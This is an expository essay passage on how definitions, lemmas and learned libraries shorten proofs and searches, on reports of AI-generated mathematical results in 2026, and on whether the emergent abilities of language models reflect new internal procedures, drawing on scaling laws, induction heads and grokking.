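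The same limit applies in practice to SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a set of clauses true or prove that there is none, because on this problem they essentially search only for resolution proofs. Grosof and colleagues gave two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, ten minutes for each size, and beyond ten holes the solvers' proofs were far longer than Cook's. But up to seven holes, the shortest known proof comes from CaDiCaL with some trimming, so on small cases the definitions add more length than they save.

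The abbreviations matter as much as the idea behind them because they keep the definitions short. Each new variable depends on three variables from the previous round, so naming each result keeps every definition to three variables. A definition written out in the original variables could contain 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, of them after 99 rounds.

Stronger proof steps do not always shorten a proof. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Kamil Braun (2026) studied a version of resolution whose clauses can also state whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. His variant of the pigeonhole problem numbers the holes in binary. He proved, with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, that the proofs remain almost exponentially long. With 2³² holes, a proof requires more than 10⁵⁵ lines. A prover therefore needs suitable abstractions, since more powerful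 reasoning about odd and even numbers does not help here.

Circuit-like structures can also shorten proofs. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) gives short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in a system based on such structures. According to the paper, all previously known short proofs of the principle used new definitions, lemmas or a rule of substitution. Nobody knows how much definitions can shorten proofs, and nobody has found a family of contradictions that provably needs exponentially long proofs in extended resolution.

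### Lemmas, sets and stronger axioms

A lemma saves steps when a proof uses it more than once. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number x has it, so does x + 1. Proving one number at a time that 2³⁰ has the property takes about a billion steps. But applying this rule twice proves the lemma that whenever x has the property, so does x + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves the same for x + 4, and so on. With thirty lemmas, each using the previous one twice, we can prove that 2³⁰ has the property in about 60 steps.

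In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that a mechanical procedure can turn any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", into one that uses no lemmas. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed independently in 1979 that the increase in length can be a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height grows with the size of the original proof. Lemmas therefore make no new theorems provable in principle, but they can greatly increase what is provable with limited resources.

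Yet proofs without lemmas have an advantage when a program is searching for a proof. In Gentzen's system, every formula in such a proof is essentially a piece of the theorem, so the program has relatively few candidates for the next step. A lemma can be any statement, so allowing lemmas makes the shortest proof shorter but gives the program more candidates to consider. The theorem about length doesn't establish which effect is greater on a particular problem.

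George Boolos found an extreme case that is easy to understand. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), he starts with three premises that define a function f on the positive whole numbers:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Two more premises state that 1 has a property D, and that if x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. A reader can see that this follows, because f(5, 5) is a positive whole number and repeatedly adding 1, starting from 1, reaches every such number. But f grows very fast. The value of f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos showed that any first-order proof from these premises has more symbols than the number f(4, 4).

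His own proof takes about a page. It uses second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of numbers. He considers the numbers that belong to every set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1, and proves that applying f to these numbers always gives another of them. The example is good evidence that a concept can replace an infeasible amount of work, even for an inference that people find obvious. A computer can check the one-page proof line by line, so the example isn't evidence that people do something a computer can't. First-order logic itself isn't the reason the other proof is so long, because a first-order theory that includes axioms about sets also has a short proof.

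Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows that moving from one order of logic to the next shortens the proofs of some theorems of arithmetic by more than any computable function chosen in advance. A related example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true, because if it had a shorter proof, arithmetic could also disprove it. Arithmetic can prove the sentence by checking every shorter string, but this proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, the argument that the sentence is true becomes a proof of a few pages. Any number with a short description could replace 10¹⁰⁰.

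Unlike Cook's saving, which uses definitions that only abbreviate, this one requires a new axiom, an extra assumption that somebody needs a reason to believe. The sentence is also about its own proofs, and the theorem does not show how often such savings occur in mathematics that people care about for other reasons.

### The cost of finding a definition

Someone who believes that more computation is enough can accept all of this and reply that a definition is only a string of symbols, which a program can find by searching with fixed rules. Extended resolution is itself a fixed set of rules. On this view, the examples show only that there must be enough computation to search for definitions as well.

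The reply is correct, but the computation required can be enormous. With 100 holes there are 10,100 variables, so there are about 10¹² ways to fill in a single definition of Cook's form, and his proof uses 333,300 definitions. Choosing them one at a time by trial and error is infeasible. But they all follow one pattern, so a program that searches for patterns has far fewer candidates to try. Levin's search would eventually find the pattern, in time that doubles with each bit of the pattern's description.

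Specialised programs have done better. Grosof and colleagues cite a method by Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere that automatically finds pigeonhole proofs using a rule more powerful than resolution, without adding new variables. These proofs have about 3.3n³ clauses when converted to the standard format. But the pigeonhole problem is a favourite test in this field, and people who knew it well designed the rule.

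Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues tried something similar with Boolos's example in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2023). Their automatic provers for higher-order logic found short proofs, including the lemmas, but people first had to decide what was worth naming and supply suitable abbreviations.

### Programs that build libraries

A program called DreamCoder tries to do the naming as well. Kevin Ellis and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, gave it a few basic functions and a collection of tasks, each with example inputs and their correct outputs. DreamCoder first searches for short programs that solve the tasks. It then rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that recur. If turning a fragment into a named function reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions, DreamCoder adds the function to the library. It also trains a neural network to predict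 which functions a new task needs, then repeats the cycle.

A library shortens the search because the number of candidates grows exponentially with a program's length. Suppose there are 20 functions to choose from at each point, and a task takes 32 of them in a row. A blind search then has 20³² candidates, or about 4 × 10⁴¹. If the library adds ten functions that reduce the length to five, there are 30⁵ candidates, or about 24 million.

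DreamCoder learned to sort lists using functions it had built while solving easier tasks. One function found the largest number in a list, and another used that function to find the nth largest. To sort a list, DreamCoder then only had to list the largest number, the second largest and so on. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search using only the original functions would take more than 10⁷² years to find the same program.

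DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of text-editing problems from a programming contest within ten minutes each before it had learned anything, and 79.6 per cent afterwards. Those figures combine the effects of the library and the neural network, so Ellis and colleagues also tested versions without one or the other. The complete program solved the most new tasks in every domain.

DreamCoder is the best evidence for the reply. Its rules for finding abstractions never changed, and the abstractions it found let it produce results that its original functions could not have produced in any feasible time. But people chose tasks of increasing difficulty so that it would find useful fragments before the hard tasks required them, and it worked in small domains where a computer can check an answer at once. In 2023, Matthew Bowers and colleagues reported that their program Stitch found libraries of abstractions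 of similar or better quality 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder.

Libraries built by language models have a weaker record. LEGO-Prover (2023) has a language model prove competition problems and store lemmas for later use. It collected more than 20,000 lemmas, and its designers reported a success rate of 50.4 per cent with the growing library and 47.1 per cent without it. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined the proofs and found no evidence that LEGO-Prover directly reused any lemma it had learned. Its advantage disappeared when they gave the plain language model the same amount of computation. A stored lemma saves no steps if the prover never reuses it, and producing it takes extra computation.

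### A success of brute force

Computation has settled some questions for which nobody could find a helpful abstraction. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² must share a colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured to avoid this. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, too many for a computer to try. Heule and colleagues divided the problem into about a million cases, using a rule designed to make the cases easy, and gave each to a SAT solver. The work took two days on 800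 processor cores. The proof filled 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

Even this proof uses lemmas, because a SAT solver saves clauses it derives and reuses them. But people chose the encoding and the rule for dividing the cases, and the solver didn't need a new concept like Cook's. The result is as certain as a short proof would make it, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825 and is little help with three colours. Nobody knows whether a short proof exists.

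More recent work mixes the two approaches. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* mentions an open problem in Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the colouring question. Mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University solved it in April 2026 with SAT solvers, code written by language models, and formal checking of the proof.

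### Known ideas in new combinations

A language model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical vocabulary. It can use any published definition and can introduce its own. Mathematicians have spent much of 2026 trying to find out which it does.

When OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra in August, experts found earlier human ideas at the centre of two of the most exciting. One result gives the first group known not to be sofic, meaning that finite structures cannot approximate it in a certain sense. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the decisive step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The other result, on packing balls in a thousand or more dimensions, relies on an argument published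 in 2016 by Stephen Miller, who accuses OpenAI of plagiarism. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped to write and formalise the proofs but that the mathematical arguments came from the model.

Henry Yuen had a similar impression of an OpenAI proof in quantum complexity theory that strengthens one of his theorems. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably collectively know. He had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier without much success.

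These accounts fit a system that has read widely and can work on a problem for a long time. They do not settle whether it forms new concepts, because new concepts are often combinations of old ones. Cook's definition, for example, combines three existing variables with an "or" and an "and", and it counts as an abstraction because every later step of the proof depends on it. A fairer test of an AI-generated idea is therefore whether it makes later work shorter.

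An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 passes this test. The model settled the geometrical claim, open since 1946, with methods from a distant field that nobody had made work on the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks and that related techniques soon solved other important problems. In another case, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis last summer but made progress on a related question about prime numbers. According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, Youness Lamzouri then confirmed Claude's result with a more intuitive argument and used it to get further than Claude had.

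### The October manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are harder to judge, because there are so many and few people have read them closely. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a claimed proof that no non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger statement that all these zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

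Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have won a human author "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted by Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believes that a companion manuscript, with a weaker bound of 11/12, is correct. According to kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, techniques that Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to it, so this is again a new result built partly on recent human work. The Free Press Journal lists the zeta work among the exceptions to the fixed procedure that produced most results in the release.

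Opinions of the rest vary. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The article also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions are so specialised or went against what experts expected. If so, the model helped choose what to study, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

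Outsiders have verified only part of the release. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty manuscripts a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Dent wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. Fewer than half of the main results have a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but says some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

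A Lean proof can also be correct without supporting the written proof published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

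The same article reports that on 26 October OpenAI released what the company says is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that any program for deciding whether a set of three-alternative clauses can all be true needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the disproof is correct, faster strategies exist for a very large class of searches. It would not conflict with Haken's theorem, which limits only resolution proofs, and it would not mean that computers can solve such problems in polynomial time.

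### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He released it only as Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said he did this because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

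Checking that code is mechanical. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each step against the rules of logic, and other programs compare the final theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis. The Lean community finished these checks within a day, and the organisation that develops the language had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the October claim about 7/8 is also true, even if OpenAI's argument for that claim is unsound.

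The proof is long, but it is very different from the 200 terabytes of coloured numbers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through 1,484,729 declarations, Lean's term for items such as definitions and theorems. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose report Torres summarises, quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof also took months of repeated work under expert guidance, unlike OpenAI's single prompts, so computation alone does not account for it.

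Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. It passed the same kinds of check. The line counts don't show how much of the reduction came from better lemmas and how much from removing repetition, but almost all of the original lines were unnecessary. A version for human readers is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide to the original argument, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

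## Larger training runs and emergent abilities

DreamCoder kept the functions it learned in a library that people could read, whereas a language model keeps what it learns in billions of weights that nobody can read directly. A larger training run, usually on a larger network and more text, produces a different program, which may use new procedures or may use the same procedures as smaller models with fewer mistakes. Most of the dispute about emergent abilities comes from trying to determine from test scores which of these has happened.

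### Scaling laws

Training software judges a model by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and the software averages it over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this average falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the curve in 2022, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this form of it as still the basis of current practice:

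L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and tokens, because text is partly unpredictable. In Hoffmann's fit, the exponents α and β were 0.34 and 0.28. Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore cuts the second term by a little over half, and multiplying the number of tokens by ten cuts the third by a little under half.

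The formula predicts an average over all kinds of text, not what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, which lacked them. They also counted as emergent some techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that helped only models above a certain size.

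| Ability or technique | Smallest model that showed it | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million weights | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought in word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
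| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is the best of these examples for the view that more of the same is enough. GPT-3 failed that test at every size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design and about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3.

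Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training could lower such thresholds, and this soon happened. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more text, with better filtering. The table describes the models of that period, so it is a poor guide to how large a model has to be today.

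### When a test gives no partial credit

A steady improvement can look like a leap if the test accepts only perfect answers. Suppose every answer is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
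| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Halving the model's errors hardly changes its score between the first two rows, but triples it between the third and fourth. A small test makes the increase look even more sudden. With 100 questions, a model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right has a 31 per cent chance of scoring zero, so it may seem to lack the ability altogether.

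Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the published leaps came from how answers were scored. They had four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy leapt with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens of each answer needed changing, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

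They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed there appeared under one of two measures. One was exact match, as in the table. The other gave a point if the model rated the correct option of a multiple-choice question above the rest. They also made a sudden leap appear in image-recognition networks that improved smoothly with size, by giving a point only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

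The arithmetic results are convincing, because Schaeffer and colleagues changed only how the answers were scored. The survey of BIG-Bench is weaker, because it relied partly on an automatic measure of suddenness, which divides the total gain by the median step from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this measure can be low even when there is an obvious leap. If four models of increasing size get 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total gain is 85 and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5, too low to count as emergent.

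Multiple-choice tests also don't fit the explanation as neatly as exact match does. The score on a single question changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. But the average over many questions jumps only if many of them change at about the same model size, and why they would still needs explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, not that they had ruled out real emergence.

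The problem can also affect measures that seem to avoid it. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They found that its output changed suddenly from fragments to proper words, with no matching change in the loss, and they interpreted this as a real reorganisation of the network. But one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words, and a seven-letter word counts as correct only if all seven letters are right.

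### Leaps that remain

Du and colleagues tested the objection on multiple-choice exams. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and measured them on 12 sets of questions. They ordered the models by loss rather than by size. Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, whether they had reached that loss with more weights or more text.

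On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were English and Chinese versions of broad exams and of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether the scoring method caused this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the exams with a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the correct option, and still found the threshold.

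They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for the four options, so lower is better. The leaps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used this measure, and here too the score improved before the threshold. But giving each option 25 per cent, which is no better than chance, produces a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and no model beat that until its loss fell to 2.2. The early improvement showed only that the models were assigning less probability to their wrong answers.

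This is good evidence that the threshold on these exams does not come from how they were marked. Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, though, rather than jumping. Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the exams, so their result doesn't show whether partial credit would smooth out the scores on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

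### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size because large runs cost too much to repeat. But two runs with the same size, data and settings differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size to find out how much the seed matters.

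The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answers backwards, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next, and a success scores 90 per cent and a failure zero, the average score rises from 27 to 63 per cent. But if only one model is trained at each size, the most likely result is a jump from zero to 90 per cent.

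Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, with the most common score jumping at a certain size while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Runs still split into successes and failures when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. So the difference between success and failure was real, but the size at which a particular curve jumped depended partly on chance. There was also a sharp boundary at three layers, where some networks learned the longer sums and none with fewer layers did. These first successes came at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so a single run at each size would have given the wrong impression of how large a network the task needs.

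To save computation with language models, the researchers started from finished Qwen models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of a model with half a billion weights scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the four letters. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them scored about 25 per cent or more. With a model three times as large, every copy reached that level at 10 per cent.

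These models kept most of their original weights, so the experiment shows how much chance affects relearning an answer format, not how much two large models trained from scratch would differ. It also suggests a modest interpretation of the threshold that Du and colleagues found. A multiple-choice question tests both knowledge and the ability to match an answer with its letter, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rise on MMLU to the matching ability. If they are right, models below the threshold may already have stored some of the answers.

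In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) treats the sensitivity of training as part of the case for genuine emergence. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the outcome as much as choosing all the weights afresh. This sensitivity helps explain why abilities are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that training has produced a new procedure, because the fall of a die is also extremely sensitive to how somebody throws it and produces none.

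### Scores and procedures

In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a whole has and its parts lack, and notes that nobody has established whether such novelty requires a discontinuity. By that definition, a property that appears gradually can be as emergent as one that appears abruptly.

A smooth rise in a network's score can hide the fact that it has learned a new operation. For example, a program that adds four-digit numbers column by column but ignores every carry gets the units digit right every time and the next three digits about half the time, so it averages 64 per cent on the last four digits. A program that carries gets all of them right. If a network starts out like the first program and then carries in a slowly growing share of its sums, its score rises smoothly from 64 to 100 per cent, even though carrying is new to it.

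A language model's loss averages over many such skills. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that its smooth curve is the sum of many small, abrupt drops. In their model, predicting text requires separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and networks learn the most useful skills first. If the nth skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n to the power −(1 + α), then the skills still missing after the first n add up to a remaining loss roughly proportional to n to the power −α. This is a power law like those in the scaling formula, even though the network acquires each skill abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the idea deserved more study.

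A leap in performance may also involve no new operation. In the 20-token example, the model that gets 99 per cent of tokens right could be using the same method as the model that gets 80 per cent right, with less noise. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the method has changed, and they have managed this in a few cases.

### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which can use different parts of the earlier text. Suppose a story has mentioned Tamsin Vale, and the word "Tamsin" has just appeared again. If a network has learned only which words usually follow others, it will give "Vale" a low probability of coming next, because the name is rare.

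Two heads in different layers can do much better. The first records, at every position, the token just before it, so the position of "Vale" carries the record "after Tamsin". The second, called an induction head, searches for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Vale" and raises the probability of that word. The method works for any repeated sequence, even nonsense that never occurred in training. It normally takes two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

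In a 2022 paper, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how these heads form. They measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, to see how much the model gained from having read more. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that they examined 34 models, and that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this change, the difference in loss was under 0.15. Afterwards it was about 0.4 regardless of the model's size, so the models typically gave the later token about one and a half times the probability of the earlier one.

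Induction heads formed during the same short phase. Olsson and colleagues had evidence beyond this timing that the heads caused the improvement. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models went through the change too. When they disabled the heads in small trained models, most of the gain from earlier text disappeared. For their larger models, they relied mainly on the timing, which alone would not prove causation.

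Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used saved copies from throughout the training of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. In a typical run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Over the same interval, some heads that had spread their attention almost evenly developed the two attention patterns that induction requires.

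Baherwani and colleagues then fed the same text to the copy from before the leap, but made its heads attend wherever those of the later copy did. Replacing the patterns of just 16 heads recovered most of the later copy's performance. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already use the right information, but the heads mainly failed to attend to the right parts of the text. They chose those heads by their effect on the same short text, so 16 is a rough figure, but the method gave similar results on three other tasks.

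The abrupt change consisted of ordinary small updates. The saved copies of the model are 1,000 updates apart, or about two billion tokens, and "abrupt" means that the change happened within one such interval, which is less than 1 per cent of the run.

A simpler experiment by the same team suggests why progress is invisible for so long. A one-layer network was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. A network that has found two of the three bits still predicts no better than chance, so its loss hardly improves until it finds the third. The total loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. Baherwani and colleagues examined one drop closely and found that it coincided with two attention heads locating the right bits for one output. When they nudged the network's attention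 towards the right bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

### From memorising to trigonometry

The best understood change of procedure comes from a very small network. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on modular arithmetic. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on examples they had not seen. Long afterwards, with no new data, they began to get those right as well. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

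Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens inside such a network. They studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 1,400 updates it resembled Block's table of conversations, in that it had memorised the training pairs and was useless on the rest.

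By about 14,000 updates it could add nearly every pair, and it did so by turning numbers into angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 stand at equal distances around a circle, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, and a total above 112 simply goes round again. The network had learned to represent each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and it combined two angles x and y by a rule from school trigonometry:

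cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A matching rule gives the sine. The network then scored each possible answer, with angle z, by cos(x + y − z), which is largest when z is the angle of the correct sum. On a single circle, the numbers next to the correct answer score 99.8 per cent as much, which leaves little margin. The network therefore used five circles, with the numbers arranged in a different order on each, and added the scores. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is further away on others.

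In support of this account, Nanda and colleagues found that the numbers the network stored for its inputs consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and that its inner units computed products of them, as the rule requires. They also found that deleting the five frequencies from the network's output destroyed its performance, while deleting everything else did no harm.

Nanda and colleagues used the same interventions on saved copies of the network to find out when the new method had developed, testing the trigonometric part of each copy by itself. That part had been improving gradually since about update 1,400, and the network had come to depend on it more and more, even for the pairs it had memorised. Accuracy on new pairs stayed poor because the memorised answers interfered. The training rule also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each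 update and so favours methods that need only small weights. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric rule does. From about update 9,400, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after that.

Both methods take a single pass through the same layers, so counting steps, as Pylyshyn proposed, would not distinguish them. Testing the network on unseen pairs does distinguish them, up to a point. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same kind of problem learn a second trigonometric method, and a perfect score is not enough to tell which of the two trigonometric methods a network uses.

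Unlike most of what language models learn, modular addition has an exact, compact solution. Language models also see far more text than they can memorise. Du and colleagues note that these models generally underfit their training text, though a model may have fitted some patterns, such as addition, long before others. Nobody has yet traced how a large model answers exam questions in nearly as much detail as Nanda and colleagues traced modular addition.

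### Size, data and length of training

In modular addition, extra updates were enough to produce a new procedure, with the same network size and data. In other cases, the new procedure came from a larger network or different data. "Compute" covers all of these, because a training run takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with similar amounts of computation but divided it differently between model size and data. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, Gopher took about 5 × 10²³ operations and Chinchilla about 6 × 10²³. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, with about 68 per cent against Gopher's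 60.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's size, from 14 million to 410 million weights | Text and number of updates | More runs learned to continue a repeated sequence, and they learned it earlier |
| Number of layers in the addition networks | Task and width of each layer | No success on longer sums below three layers |
| Share of exam questions in Qwen's further training | Size | From near zero to at least about chance level |
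| Number of updates in modular addition | Size and data | From memorised answers to a general method |

A larger network differs from a longer run because a deeper network may have room for a procedure that a shallow one could never fit into a single pass. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks could add perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer sums, however wide the layer was. In the Pythia models, by contrast, size mainly made models more likely to learn the procedure for the repetition task. Some small models learned it too, so it could fit into a small network.

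A model may also fail a test because the question does not bring out a procedure that the model has. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, unlocked abilities that smaller models had not shown. If a short round of fine-tuning is enough, most of the procedure was probably there already. But fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a better score afterwards does not by itself show whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the extra training.

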